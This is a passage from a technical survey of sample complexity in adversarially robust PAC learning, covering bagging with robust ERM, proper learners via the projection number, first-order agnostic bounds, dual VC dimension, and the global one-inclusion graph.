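with probability at least 1-δ. For the same d, ε and δ as before, about 117,000 examples are enough, a tenth of what Markov's inequality requires. The advantage increases as δ falls. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes only about 900 more examples here, while the Markov bound rises to 120 million.

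Montasser also uses prefixes, but combines all the predictors in one vote. To build each voter, the learner picks a random t between m/4 and m-1, draws a bootstrap sample of size t from the first t examples, and runs RERM on it. The proof maintains a margin between the votes for the right and wrong labels, so that a finite number of random voters can replace the full set of possible voters.

When U(x) = {x}, RERM is ERM, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument becomes a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary realizable learning. Kasper Green Larsen had already proved in 2023 that ordinary bagging attains this rate, but his analysis is much more involved and builds on Hanneke's.

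### Proper learners for some classes

The counting argument also gives a proper robust learner for classes in which some member always resembles a majority vote closely enough. The projection number k measures this resemblance. It is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for every finite collection of hypotheses from H, some member of H agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than a 1/k fraction of the collection disagrees with that vote.

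For thresholds, k = 2, because the middle threshold agrees with the majority. For closed intervals, including the empty interval, k = 3. The earlier vote of [0, 1], [0, 3] and [2, 3] rules out k = 2, since no interval equals their majority. To show that k = 3 is enough, suppose more than two thirds of the intervals in a collection contain a point a, and more than two thirds contain a point b. Then more than a third contain both points, and therefore everything between them. So the shortest interval covering every point that more than two thirds of the intervals contain agrees with the majority wherever the definition requires it. If there are no such points, the empty interval agrees with the majority wherever required.

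For the class on which every proper learner fails, k is infinite. In a large collection of hypotheses from one part of that class, almost all output +1 at any given point near their centres, but no member of H outputs +1 at all of these points.

When k is finite, the learner can replace each vote over fits with the member of H that the definition provides. This member errs at a witness only if at least a share 1/k of the fits err there. Repeating the count with 1/k in place of 1/2 gives of order kd log k leave-one-out errors. A final vote over prefixes would again leave H, so the learner instead selects a few prefix classifiers at random and returns the one with the fewest robust errors on fresh examples. It needs of order

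(kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for every perturbation set. This improves on the best earlier bound for ordinary proper learning in terms of k, from 2020, which was proportional to k². For intervals k is a constant, so a proper learner attains the optimal robust rate whatever the adversary can do.

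## How many examples are enough when no hypothesis is perfectly robust?

In the agnostic case, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for every perturbation set, as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved this as part of a sharper result that depends on R*, the lowest robust risk in H. When R* is close to 0, the learner needs hardly more examples than in the realizable case. Earlier agnostic bounds came from a reduction to the realizable case, which works with any realizable robust learner but adds logarithmic factors.

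### Errors on the training examples

The realizable proofs rely on RERM being correct on every perturbation of every training example. This is impossible when two training examples with opposite labels share a perturbation. For example, a threshold learner might train on 0.44 with label -1 and 0.56 with label +1. An adversary with a reach of 0.1 can move either example to any point from 0.46 to 0.54, so no classifier is robustly correct on both.

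Binomial bagging runs RERM on all four subsets of this sample. The table shows one possible set of fits and the number of errors they make at two witnesses, the point 0.54 for the negative example and the point 0.46 for the positive one.

| Examples kept | Threshold t | Errors on omitted examples | Errors on kept examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
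| both | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The error in the last row could not occur in the realizable case, and the counting argument depended on this.

A second difficulty is that a majority vote can have a higher robust risk than any of its voters. Suppose three fits each have robust risk 0.2. Their errors fall on three groups of examples, each with probability 0.1, and in each group a different pair of fits errs at the same perturbation. The majority is then wrong on all three groups, so its robust risk is 0.3. With more voters, the majority's risk can approach twice their average risk. This doubling is harmless when R* is 0, but when R* is 0.2 it can leave an excess risk of almost 0.2 that more data need not remove.

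A different cut-off can avoid these errors. If all three groups have label +1, then on each group one fit in three still gives the right label, so a learner that outputs +1 whenever at least a third of the fits do would be correct. On other data, the same rule could cause new errors on negative examples. The best cut-off therefore depends on the distribution, and the learner has to estimate it.

### Reducing the problem to the realizable case

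Montasser and colleagues avoided both difficulties in 2019 by discarding the examples that cause them. They adapted an argument that Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff had given for ordinary learning in 2016. Let M be the number of examples that a realizable robust learner needs for ε = δ = 1/3. The reduction has three steps:

1. Run RERM on the whole sample and discard every example on which it makes a robust error. The remaining examples form a largest possible subsample on which some hypothesis in H is perfectly robust.
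2. Use the realizable learner as a weak learner. However we distribute weight over the remaining examples, some M of them, possibly with repeats, lead it to a classifier that fails robustly on at most a third of the weight.
3. Combine such classifiers with α-Boost, which here reduces an example's weight only if the latest classifier is correct on all its perturbations. After at most 1 + 48 ln m rounds, more than half of the classifiers are robustly correct on each remaining example, and so is their majority vote.

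The vote can fail only on discarded examples, so it makes no more robust errors on the sample than the best hypothesis in H. This boosting step runs directly on the examples, without the inflated sample used by the 2019 learner for the realizable case, because the weak learner already handles the perturbations.

To show that the vote also does well on new data, the proof again uses sample compression. The vote depends on at most M(1 + 48 ln m) training examples, which gives an excess robust risk of at most

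2√((M(1 + 48 ln m) ln m + ln(2/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1-δ, once m is at least twice the number of stored examples. One logarithm comes from the number of boosting rounds and the other from the number of ways to choose each stored example. Solving for m gives a sample complexity of order

(M log²(M/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

The constants also matter, because even with M = 10 and a million examples, the bound on the excess is about 0.61 for δ = 0.01.

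With the realizable learner of 2019, M is of order d·d* log(d·d*), so the agnostic bound can also be exponential in d. Montasser used bagging as the weak learner instead, which reduces M to order d. The result is a majority vote of majority votes, with an excess robust risk of order

√((d log² m + log(1/δ))/m).

This removes the exponential dependence on d but keeps the log² m factor. The bound also does not improve when R* is small. Even when the problem is almost realizable, with the best hypothesis failing on only one example in ten thousand, the guaranteed excess falls as 1/√m, up to logarithms.

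### A bound that depends on the best robust risk

Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem covers every class H with finite VC dimension d and every perturbation set. For every distribution, sample size m and δ, their learner returns a classifier whose robust risk, with probability at least 1-δ, is at most

R* + C(√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m),

where C is a universal constant. Researchers call this a first-order bound, because its main term shrinks with the best achievable risk. When R* = 0, the square root disappears and the realizable rate remains. Since R* is never above 1, the bound also gives the general agnostic rate. Between these extremes, the number of examples is of order

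(d + log(1/δ))(1/ε + R*/ε²).

The next table gives the values of m found by solving the bound with d = 10, δ = 0.01 and C = 1. The last column shows how much m grows when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

| R* | Examples for ε = 0.01 | Examples for ε = 0.001 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,461 | 14,605 | 10 times |
| 0.001 | 2,001 | 38,200 | 19 times |
| 0.01 | 3,824 | 174,000 | 46 times |
| 0.05 | 10,010 | 759,000 | 76 times |
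| 0.2 | 32,100 | 2,950,000 | 92 times |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples at a rate of 1/ε and a hundred times as many at a rate of 1/ε². The rate changes from the first to the second around R* = ε, and when R* is below ε, the problem needs about as many examples as a realizable one. Montasser's agnostic bound, with its constant also set to 1, requires about 30 million examples for ε = 0.01, whatever R* is.

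These numbers show how the bounds scale, not how much data a learner would need in practice. Hanneke and Shaeiri do not give a value for C, and one of the lemmas they use has a constant of 223,000. That lemma comes from *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026), which proved the corresponding theorem for ordinary learning a month earlier, with a final constant of 7·10^8. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound in that theorem stays above 1 until the sample has more than ten billion examples.

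### The learner

The learner keeps the bagging scores instead of turning them into votes straight away. The score of an input z is the share of fits that output +1 there. For m ≥ 6, let k be m/3, rounded down. The learner then does the following:

1. For each t from k to 2k-1, compute the binomial bagging score b_t from the first t examples.
2. Average these k scores into a single score g.
3. On examples 2k+1 to 3k, find the cut-off u for which the rule "output +1 where g(z) ≥ u" makes the fewest robust errors, and return that rule.

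Given 3,000 examples, the learner uses the first 1,999 to determine the scores and the last 1,000 to determine the cut-off. Only the proof uses example 2,000, as a fresh test for the last score. The cut-off may be as low as 0 or as high as 2, so the two constant classifiers are always available. The learner does not use R*, d or δ.

### Leave-one-out errors with noise

The proof needs a loss for scores, so for each example i, let p_i be the largest share of fits trained without i that mislabel the same perturbation of x_i. In the small threshold example, p_i is 1 for both examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any hypothesis in H makes on the sample. The aim is to show that the sum of the p_i is not much larger than r.

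Choose a perturbation z_i for each example at which the share p_i occurs, and keep each training example with probability 1/2, as in binomial bagging. Then compare the errors of the resulting fit on omitted and kept examples:

- *Omitted examples.* Each example is missing half the time, and the fit then errs at z_i with probability p_i. The expected number of these errors is half the total of the p_i.
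- *Kept examples.* RERM makes no more robust errors on the kept examples than any other hypothesis does. The best hypothesis for the full sample makes r errors, and on average half of them are on kept examples. The expected number of errors on kept examples is therefore at most r/2.

In the table of four subsets, r = 1. The fits average 1 error on omitted examples and 1/4 on kept ones, which is below r/2. Under the second point, RERM no longer has to be correct on every kept example, but it errs on them no more often than the best hypothesis would.

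It remains to bound the difference between the two counts. For a hypothesis chosen in advance, an error is equally likely to fall on an omitted or a kept example. Over N examples the difference is then zero on average and typically at most about √N. RERM chooses its hypothesis after seeing the subset, so the difference can be larger, but it cannot exceed the largest difference over all of H. A standard bound for classes of VC dimension d limits the average of this maximum to order √(dN). As in the realizable case, the perturbations z_i are fixed before the random subset, so only the ordinary VC dimension matters. Together these facts give

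total of the p_i ≤ r + c√(dN),

for a universal constant c.

If N is the whole sample, this is not good enough. An extra √(dm) errors among m examples amount to an error rate of √(d/m), even when R* is tiny. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore truncate the loss. They choose a level α between 0 and 1/8 and replace p_i with p_i - α, or with 0 if p_i is below α. Only the N examples with p_i > α now count, and each of them contributes α less than before. The total truncated loss is at most

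r + c√(dN) - αN ≤ r + c²d/(4α).

The last step holds for every N, because αN eventually grows faster than √(dN). With d = 10, c = 1 and α = 0.1, the extra term is at most 25 for any sample size. Without truncation, it would be about 316 for 10,000 examples and 3,162 for a million.

### From the sample to new data

Prefix averaging turns the leave-one-out bound into a bound on new examples that holds with high probability. As in the realizable case, the proof tests each score b_t on example t+1. It then relates the loss on fresh data to the leave-one-out bound by comparing each with the total loss in these tests.

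Both comparisons, and a third between the sample errors of a fixed hypothesis h and its robust risk, hold up to a factor of 1+α and an additive term of order log(1/δ)/α. An additive error of order 1/√m, as in the reduction, would have ruled out the faster rate for small R*. Chaining the comparisons shows that the average truncated loss of the scores b_t on new data is at most

(1+α)³R_U(h) + C(d + log(1/δ))/(αk).

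The averaged score g satisfies the same bound because the truncated loss is convex, so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. A majority vote over the prefixes would bring back the factor of two.

### Choosing the cut-off

The last step turns the score g into a classifier by choosing a cut-off. The classifier makes a robust error on a negative example exactly when the highest score in U(x) reaches the cut-off, and on a positive example exactly when the lowest score falls below it. Each held-out example therefore reduces to one number and one label. Choosing the cut-off is then the ordinary problem of learning a threshold on a line, which has VC dimension 1 regardless of the size of the perturbation sets.

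If an example has score loss p, the cut-offs between 0 and 1 that misclassify it form an interval of length p at one end of the range. The part of this interval between α and 1-α has length at most p-α, which is the truncated loss. A random cut-off between α and 1-α therefore has an expected robust risk of at most the truncated loss of g divided by 1-2α, so some cut-off in that range does at least as well. In the earlier example with three groups, a random cut-off between 0 and 1 has an expected robust risk of 0.2, the average risk of the fits, while the cut-off at 1/2 has a robust risk of 0.3.

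The learner has to find a good cut-off from k held-out examples. If the best cut-off has robust risk Q, the lemma of Mathiasen and colleagues bounds the additional risk by a constant times

√(Q log(12/δ)/k) + log(12/δ)/k.

This contains neither d nor a factor of log k, so learning the cut-off does not worsen the rate.

Combining the steps gives an excess robust risk of order

αR* + (d + log(1/δ))/(αm).

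A small α keeps the first term low but raises the second. When R* is 0, a constant α is best and the excess is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. For larger R*, the two terms balance when α is about √((d + log(1/δ))/(R*m)), and each then matches the square-root term in the theorem in size. Since α appears only in the analysis, it can depend on R*, which the learner does not know.

### Why no uniform bound can be better

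The lower bound again comes from ordinary learning, where U(x) = {x}. Mathiasen and colleagues state a lower bound that has the same two terms as the theorem and follows from constructions by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. For every learner and all admissible values of d, m, δ and R*, there is a class of VC dimension d and a distribution on which the excess risk is at least of this order with probability at least δ.

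A version of the coin problem explains the factor R*/ε². Suppose D puts total mass 2R* on about d shattered points whose labels are nearly fair coin tosses, and the rest on a point whose label is certain. The best risk is then about R*. To get within ε of it, the learner must detect a bias of order ε/R* in most of the coins, which takes on the order of d(R*/ε)² tosses in total. Only a fraction 2R* of the examples are tosses, so the learner needs on the order of dR*/ε² examples.

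Even for ordinary learning, an upper bound of this form was new in August 2026. In 2024, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy had proved it up to a factor of log⁵(m/d) in the second term. Mathiasen and colleagues removed this factor with an algorithm based on the one-inclusion graph. Hanneke and Shaeiri use bagging instead of the graph, and when U(x) = {x}, their argument gives a shorter proof of the same ordinary bound.

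For a particular U, the known lower bound in the agnostic case is of order (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε², which may be far below the uniform upper bound. The two bounds are consistent because a uniform bound must also hold when U(x) = {x}, where RS_U equals d.

Although the uniform rates are equal, robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning on the same data. When the points a+ and a- in each of the n shared blocks occur almost equally often, ordinary learning requires no examples, but robust learning can require on the order of n/ε².

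## How many robust fits must be combined?

In the realizable case, O(d* + log(1/δ)) RERM fits are enough to reach the optimal rate, where d* is the dual VC dimension. Montasser proved this and also showed that, for some classes, a learner that can access H only through RERM needs at least d* calls. The number of examples no longer depends on d*, but the number of fits still does. For some classes with d = 10, such a learner needs at least 2,047 fits.

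### From all subsamples to a few

The optimal bounds rely on votes over far too many robust fits to compute, so a practical learner draws N of those fits at random and takes their majority vote.

If a quarter of all fits mislabel an input z, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that at least half of N random fits mislabel it by e^(-N/8). With 74 fits, the chance is below one in 10,000. This would nearly be enough in ordinary learning, because a majority vote that is wrong on one input in 10,000 adds only that much to the risk.

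With an adversary, one bad point in U(x) is enough for an error. If U(x) contains k points, the chance of an error can be k times as large, so N has to grow like 8 ln k. For the colour pictures with 17^3,072 perturbations, this is about 70,000 fits. For infinite perturbation sets, the calculation gives no bound.

The dual VC dimension gives a bound that does not depend on k. With the roles of points and hypotheses exchanged, each input z acts as a classifier of hypotheses, and these classifiers form a class of VC dimension d*, the dual class. The N random fits are now a random sample, and the share of them that output +1 at z is a sample average. By uniform convergence, all these averages are within τ of their true values at once, with probability at least 1-δ, if N is at least of order

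(d* + log(1/δ))/τ².

There may be infinitely many inputs z, but by Sauer's lemma they produce at most (eN/d*)^d* patterns of answers on N ≥ d* fits. For each pattern, the chance of a poor estimate falls exponentially in N, so the chance of a poor estimate on any pattern is small once N is a large enough multiple of d*. Moran and Yehudayoff used the same argument to reduce the number of votes in their compression scheme.

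For thresholds, the share of fits that output +1 at z is the share whose threshold is at most z. Estimating this share at every z is the classical problem of estimating a cumulative distribution from a sample. With probability 99%, 43 fits are enough to estimate the share to within 1/4 at every z simultaneously.

### Why the full vote needs a margin

Thinning reliably preserves only clear majorities. If 51% of all fits label z correctly, a random selection of them can easily have an incorrect majority. The basic leave-one-out bound does not rule out such narrow majorities, because it counts only the examples on which at least half of the fits are wrong.

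Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore count an example as bad if at least a quarter of the fits trained without it mislabel the same perturbation of it. Their counting argument still applies, giving at most about 210d bad examples, compared with 60d errors before. On every other example, more than three quarters of the fits are correct at each perturbation, so a thinned vote with precision 1/4 is still correct.

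Montasser requires more than seven eighths of the votes to be correct for each prefix of the sample. For all but a small share of examples, more than three quarters of the votes are then still correct after averaging over prefixes, and more than five eighths after thinning. In both proofs, the margin affects only the constant factor in the number of examples.

The two learners differ more in the number of calls. Hanneke and Shaeiri thin the vote separately for each of about 3m/4 prefixes, using on the order of d* + log(m/δ) fits each time. Montasser's learner has only one vote to thin, so its total does not grow with m. In the agnostic case, Montasser's reduction repeats the procedure in each boosting round and makes on the order of d*(log m + log(1/δ)) calls.

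### A class that needs d* calls

In Montasser's lower bound, the learner knows U but can find out about H only by submitting data sets to RERM and evaluating the hypotheses it returns. For every d and m, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1)-1 such that every learner making at most d*-1 calls to RERM fails on some class in the family. For that class and some robustly realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk after m examples is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

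Each class contains K hypotheses, numbered 1 to K. The points that matter lie in separate blocks, and each point has a hidden name (b, J), where b is a label and J is a set of at most B = 2^d - 1 hypothesis numbers. Hypothesis i gives the point the label b unless i is in J, in which case it gives the opposite label. Every block contains one point for each possible name.

The sets J are small enough to keep the VC dimension at d. To shatter d+1 points, H would need 2B+2 hypotheses that split evenly at each point, with B+1 on each side, but at any point, at most B hypotheses deviate from b. The sets are also large enough to make d* equal to 2B+1. No matter how we divide 2B+1 hypotheses into two groups, the smaller group has at most B members, so some point has exactly that group as its J.

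Each example comes from a random block, a fair-coin label y, and a random set A that contains almost every hypothesis number but never the target's. The perturbation set consists of all points (y, J) in the block for which J lies inside A. Hypothesis i is robustly correct on the example exactly when i is not in A, so the target is always correct and every other hypothesis fails on almost every example.

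A classifier that labelled each point (b, J) as b would have robust risk 0. But the learner does not know the random order of the names in each block, and each training example reveals information only about its own block.

With d = 1, B is 1 and d* is 3, so the learner may make two calls. Suppose RERM returns h_1 and h_2, neither of which is the target. Two points in each block then cause trouble:

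| Name of the point | Correct label | h_1 | h_2 | All other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, {1}) | + | - | + | + |
| (-1, {2}) | - | - | + | - |

Each of the two fits gives both points the same label, so the fits do not help the learner tell the points apart. For larger d, we split the fits (at most 2B) into two groups of at most B. We use the first group as J for the point with label +1 and the second group as J for the point with label -1. Every fit in the first group labels both points -1, and every fit in the second labels both +1.

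On a block outside the training sample, the learner must label both points without knowing which is which. The adversary can use the positive point if y = +1 and the negative one if y = -1. The four combinations of y and the order of the two points are equally likely, and any choice of labels leads to an error in two of them. The expected robust risk is therefore close to 1/2. Montasser's exact bound is 0.49, and since the risk is at most 1, the risk must exceed 1/5 with probability above 1/3.

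This argument works only if the learner almost never obtains the target and learns little about the hidden order from RERM's choice among equally good hypotheses. Montasser ensures both by making the class very large. For d = 1 and m = 100, there are more than 10^351 hypotheses and about 800 million blocks. On average, about 3,000 wrong hypotheses fit all 100 examples. RERM's two answers carry at most about 2,300 bits, far too few to reveal the order of the two points in more than a tiny share of the blocks.

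Since each family is built for a particular m, a larger sample can still help on any one class. In the case above, a single RERM call on about 4,000 examples would succeed, by a union bound over the hypotheses. The theorem rules out a sample size that depends only on d, d*, ε and δ and is enough for every class when the learner makes fewer than d* calls. It applies only to learners that access H through RERM. A learner that knew the names could label every point correctly without any data or calls.

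On these classes, d* is the exact threshold for guaranteeing a robust majority vote. At any point (b, J), at most B hypotheses deviate from b, so the majority of any 2B+1 different hypotheses outputs b. Any d* different hypotheses therefore have a perfectly robust majority, even if each one fails on almost every example.

### Three fits are enough without an adversary

In ordinary realizable learning, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed that a majority vote of three ERM fits achieves the optimal rate, as Aden-Ali and colleagues had conjectured. The vote errs only where at least two of the fits err, so its risk is at most the sum, over the three pairs, of the probability that both fits err. Each of these probabilities is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. The constant in the final bound is ten million, but the number of fits does not depend on H.

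An adversary can search for a point where the fits' errors overlap rather than rely on chance. In Montasser's construction with d = 2, B is 3, so every block contains points that any three hypotheses all mislabel. Each hypothesis mislabels only a tiny share of the points in a block, but nearly every perturbation set contains a point that all three fits mislabel. The vote therefore has a robust risk close to 1 unless one of the fits is the target.

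### What an efficient RERM would give

The table compares learners for the realizable case, leaving out constants, most logarithmic factors and the term for δ in the number of examples.

| Learner | RERM calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One fit, at most k perturbations per input | 1 | d log k/ε |
| Boosting (2019) | m^d | d·d*/ε |
| Binomial bagging, thinned | m(d* + log(m/δ)) | d/ε |
| Montasser's bagging | d* + log(1/δ) | d/ε |

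The first and last rows show a trade-off between examples and calls. When each U(x) is finite, one fit is enough if the learner has a factor of log k more examples.

The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues makes on the order of m^d calls, and it has to run its boosting rounds one after another because each round's weights depend on the previous fits. Amin Karbasi and Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2024 that substantially reducing the number of boosting rounds can require exponentially more calls. Bagging avoids this problem because every subsample is available from the start, so all the RERM calls can run in parallel.

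If RERM runs in polynomial time for some H and U, then robust learning in the realizable case also takes polynomial time, provided d* is not too large. This condition matters for a family of classes whose VC dimension grows with the number of features, because d* can then grow exponentially. For a single fixed class, d* is a constant, so the condition is not a concern.

In the agnostic case, Montasser also requires an efficient way to check whether a hypothesis is robustly correct on an example. The boosting step appears to need this check for majority votes as well as for single members of H, and checking a vote can be much harder. Checking one halfspace on a Euclidean ball takes a single inequality, but checking a vote of many halfspaces requires finding out whether half of them are wrong at the same point of the ball.

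None of this shows that RERM is efficient. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* cites a problem from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues that is easy to learn non-robustly but, under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, intractable to learn robustly. For such a problem, either RERM is intractable or d* is too large. Adversarial training may also leave robust errors on the training examples, while the realizable guarantee assumes there are none.

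The same 2020 paper constructs a substitute for RERM from an ordinary learner when each U(x) has at most k points. The construction adds all perturbations to the data, boosts the ordinary learner for on the order of log(mk) rounds, and thins the resulting vote to on the order of d* members. The output is robustly correct on the training examples, but it belongs to a class of votes whose VC dimension can be of order d·d* log d*. Bagging with this substitute therefore makes the number of examples depend on d* again. The paper also proves that any reduction using only an ordinary learner must, in the worst case, call it a number of times that grows with log k.

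Many common classes besides halfspaces and some neural networks have a small d*. The symmetry argument for halfspaces extends to any class that labels x by the sign of an inner product between r parameters and r features of x, and shows that d* is at most r. Quadratic rules in ten variables have this form with r = 66, counting the constant, linear and quadratic terms. Taking majority votes of N members of H increases d* by at most a factor of order log N.

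### When the vote can return to H

A vote of hundreds of models is expensive to store and run, so it would help to replace it with a single member of H. This is possible when the projection number k_p is finite, so that some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a 1/k_p fraction of the voters disagree with it. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner then needs of order

(k_p d log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

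examples, for every perturbation set.

The leave-one-out count behind this bound works for any fraction τ of wrong fits. If q examples each have a perturbation that at least a fraction τ of the fits trained without that example mislabel, then

2^(τq/4) ≤ (4/τ)(eq/d)^d for q ≥ d ≥ 1.

With τ = 1/k_p, the smallest fraction that can make the projected vote err, this limits q to order k_p d log k_p. The learner must also thin the vote more carefully, because it has to distinguish a disagreement of 1/k_p from one of 1/(2k_p). The general thinning bound therefore requires on the order of k_p²(d* + log(1/δ)) fits for each vote. The definition guarantees that a suitable member of H exists but does not provide a way to compute it.

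Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues introduced k_p in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) to study proper learning without an adversary. They showed that k_p = p+2 for halfspaces in p dimensions whose boundary need not pass through the origin. The upper bound has a short proof on a finite set of points. Suppose that fewer than a 1/(p+2) fraction of a collection of halfspaces disagrees with the majority at each point, but no halfspace matches the majority's labels on the whole set. By a theorem of Paul Kirchberger, there are then p+2 points in the set on which no halfspace matches those labels. But the halfspaces that disagree with the majority at one or more of these p+2 points make up less than the whole collection, so some halfspace agrees with it at all of them, which is a contradiction.

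Projection can help even for halfspaces in the plane, where d = 3 and k_p = 4. Place 2^m points z_b on a circle, one for each string b of m bits, and let U(x_i) contain the points z_b with b_i = 1. A halfspace that labels z_b negative and the other points positive then fails on exactly the examples (x_i, +1) with b_i = 1. The robust loss class therefore shatters all m examples, so a badly chosen RERM can need arbitrarily many examples as m grows, whereas the projected vote needs only on the order of (1 + log(1/δ))/ε. This does not contradict the earlier result for halfspaces, which requires every perturbation set to have the same shape.

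For halfspaces, a well-chosen RERM does even better. When the perturbation sets are closed and bounded, the learner can choose the halfspace with the widest gap between the perturbations of the positive and the negative examples. At most p+1 training examples determine this halfspace, and removing any other example leaves it unchanged. Bousquet and colleagues proved that this stability gives the optimal rate in ordinary learning. Their argument also works with robust loss, so this proper learner needs on the order of (p + log(1/δ))/ε examples, while the main term of the projection bound is of order p² log p/ε.

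The class of singletons, which output +1 at one point and -1 everywhere else, shows that adding one hypothesis can make proper learning possible. On an infinite set, the projection number of this class is infinite, because the majority of three different singletons is -1 everywhere and no singleton is. Proper learning is then impossible for some perturbation sets. Take 3m centres, all labelled -1, and give each set S of m centres its own point z_S. Let U(x_i) contain z_S when x_i is in S, along with every point that is not one of the z_S. Each singleton at a point z_S fails at exactly m centres, and all other singletons fail at every centre, so the earlier obstacle to proper learning applies. Combining these constructions for all m rules out every proper learner. If we add the constant classifier -1 to H, the VC dimension is still 1, but k_p falls to 2 and proper learning reaches the optimal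 rate for every perturbation set.

A class with infinite k_p can still be properly learnable for some U. The class of singletons on a whole-number grid has a proper learner that needs no examples when the adversary can change a point's coordinates by at most 1.

It is also unclear whether the factor k_p log k_p is necessary. Bousquet and colleagues proved a lower bound for ordinary proper learning that contains log(k_p)/ε when k_p is finite and equal to two related measures, which is true for every finite class. In their construction, no hypothesis is correct on all k_p points, but for each point some hypothesis is wrong only there. The distribution leaves out one point, and a proper learner has to find out which. This is the coupon collector's problem, and it takes on the order of k_p log k_p draws. For fixed d, the known bounds leave a gap between log k_p and k_p log k_p.

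## Which dimension governs a particular class with a particular perturbation set?

For a given pair (H, U), the realizable sample complexity is of order D_U/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where D_U is the dimension that Montasser and colleagues derived in 2022 from a graph whose vertices are data sets. D_U is at most a constant times d and can be far smaller. It is awkward to calculate, but nobody has proved that a simpler dimension can replace it.

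The uniform bound of order d/ε cannot characterize the sample complexity of each class and perturbation set, because it has to hold even for an adversary who can change nothing. For the one-sided blocks, the three-point blocks in which only a+ can turn into z, the bound grows with the number of blocks, although a learner that knows U needs no examples. Whether a learner can do better than the bound in such cases depends on how it uses U.

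### Learners that see U only at the training points

Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it knows H completely but knows U only through the sets U(x_i) of its training examples. They proved that there is a class H such that, for every local learner and every sample size m, the learner fails with some perturbation set U, while a learner that knows all of U succeeds with no examples.

Their proof uses infinitely many three-point blocks. A fair coin for each block decides whether z belongs to U(a+) or to U(a-), so every block is one-sided but the side varies. D is uniform over the 6m examples (a+, +1) and (a-, -1) from 3m of the blocks. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m blocks. In each of the other blocks, of which there are at least 2m, it has to label z without knowing the result of the coin toss, and half the time the label is wrong. The adversary can then cause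 an error on one example of mass 1/(6m). The expected robust risk is at least

2m × 1/2 × 1/(6m) = 1/6,

so it is at least 1/6 for some fixed results of the tosses. A learner that knows U everywhere gives each z the label of the neighbour that can turn into it, and never errs.

Bagging is a local learner because RERM compares hypotheses only on the perturbation sets of training examples, and the agnostic version also chooses its cut-off from such sets. The failure of local learners does not contradict the uniform bounds, because the class in the proof has infinite VC dimension. With only n blocks, d = n and bagging succeeds with order n/ε examples. Setting m = n/3 in the calculation above shows that no local learner can guarantee an expected risk below 1/6 from n/3 examples. At constant accuracy, bagging is therefore optimal among local learners on these blocks up to a constant factor, and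 a learner must use U at the test input to improve on it by more than that.

Adversarial training is local in the same sense. Montasser and colleagues give randomized smoothing as an example of a practical method that is not local. It classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of that input.

### The one-inclusion graph without an adversary

The optimal learner for a given pair generalizes the one-inclusion graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. In ordinary learning, this graph has one vertex for each way that H can label n given points, and an edge between any two labellings that differ at a single point. For thresholds on three points there are four labellings, which form a path:

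(-, -, -), (-, -, +), (-, +, +), (+, +, +).

To predict the label of one point from the labels of the others, the learner finds the labellings that agree with those labels. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the learner chooses between them using an orientation, which gives every edge a direction. It predicts the labelling to which the edge points, so it errs exactly when the edge points away from the true labelling. The number of leave-one-out errors on a data set is therefore the out-degree of the true labelling, the number of edges that leave it. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth obtained their bound of d leave-one-out errors from an orientation in which every out-degree is at most d. On the path above, pointing every edge to the right gives out-degrees of at most 1.

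With an adversary, the learner receives a perturbation z of the fresh point x instead of x itself. The argument above no longer applies, because it treats the test point as one more draw from D, interchangeable with the training points, and z is not drawn from D. The graph also depends on the test input, so two perturbations of the same x give different graphs, whose orientations may lead to different labels. A robust learner has to give both perturbations the same label.

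### A graph of data sets

Montasser and colleagues solve both problems with a single graph that covers every possible data set and test input at once. The global one-inclusion graph for data sets of size n has the following parts:

1. *Vertices.* Each vertex is a collection of n labelled examples, possibly with repeats, on which some h in H is robustly correct.
2. *Edges.* Two data sets are joined if they agree on n-1 examples and if their remaining examples, (x, y) and (x', y'), have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. There is one edge for each such z.
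3. *Adversarial out-degree.* Given an orientation, this is the number of examples in a data set that have at least one outgoing edge. An example counts once however many of its edges leave, because the adversary needs only one bad perturbation.

Any orientation gives a learner. Given a training set S of n-1 examples and a point z to label, the learner lists every data set that is a vertex and consists of S plus one example (x, +1) with z in U(x). It makes a second list in the same way with label -1. An edge for z joins every data set on one list to every data set on the other. If some data set has edges for z and they all point to it, the learner outputs the label of that data set's extra example. This cannot happen for both labels, because the edge between the two data sets would have to point both ways. If one list is empty, the learner outputs the other list's label. In all remaining cases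 it outputs +1.

Now take any vertex v and leave out one of its examples, (x, y). If all the edges of this example point to v, the learner is robustly correct on it. Whichever z in U(x) the adversary picks, v is on the list for y, and every relevant edge points to it. A leave-one-out error can therefore occur only at an example with an outgoing edge. By the same exchange of training and test examples as in the analysis of bagging, the expected robust risk after n-1 examples is at most

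(largest adversarial out-degree)/n.

### What the graph looks like for the blocks

In the shared version of the blocks, where z belongs to both U(a+) and U(a-), a vertex can contain only examples of the form (a+, +1) or (a-, -1), and never both from the same block. There are 2^n data sets with exactly one example from each of the n blocks, and two are joined when they differ in one block. These data sets form an n-dimensional cube in the graph, with n·2^(n-1) edges. Their average out-degree within the cube is therefore n/2 in every orientation, so some data set has out-degree at least n/2.

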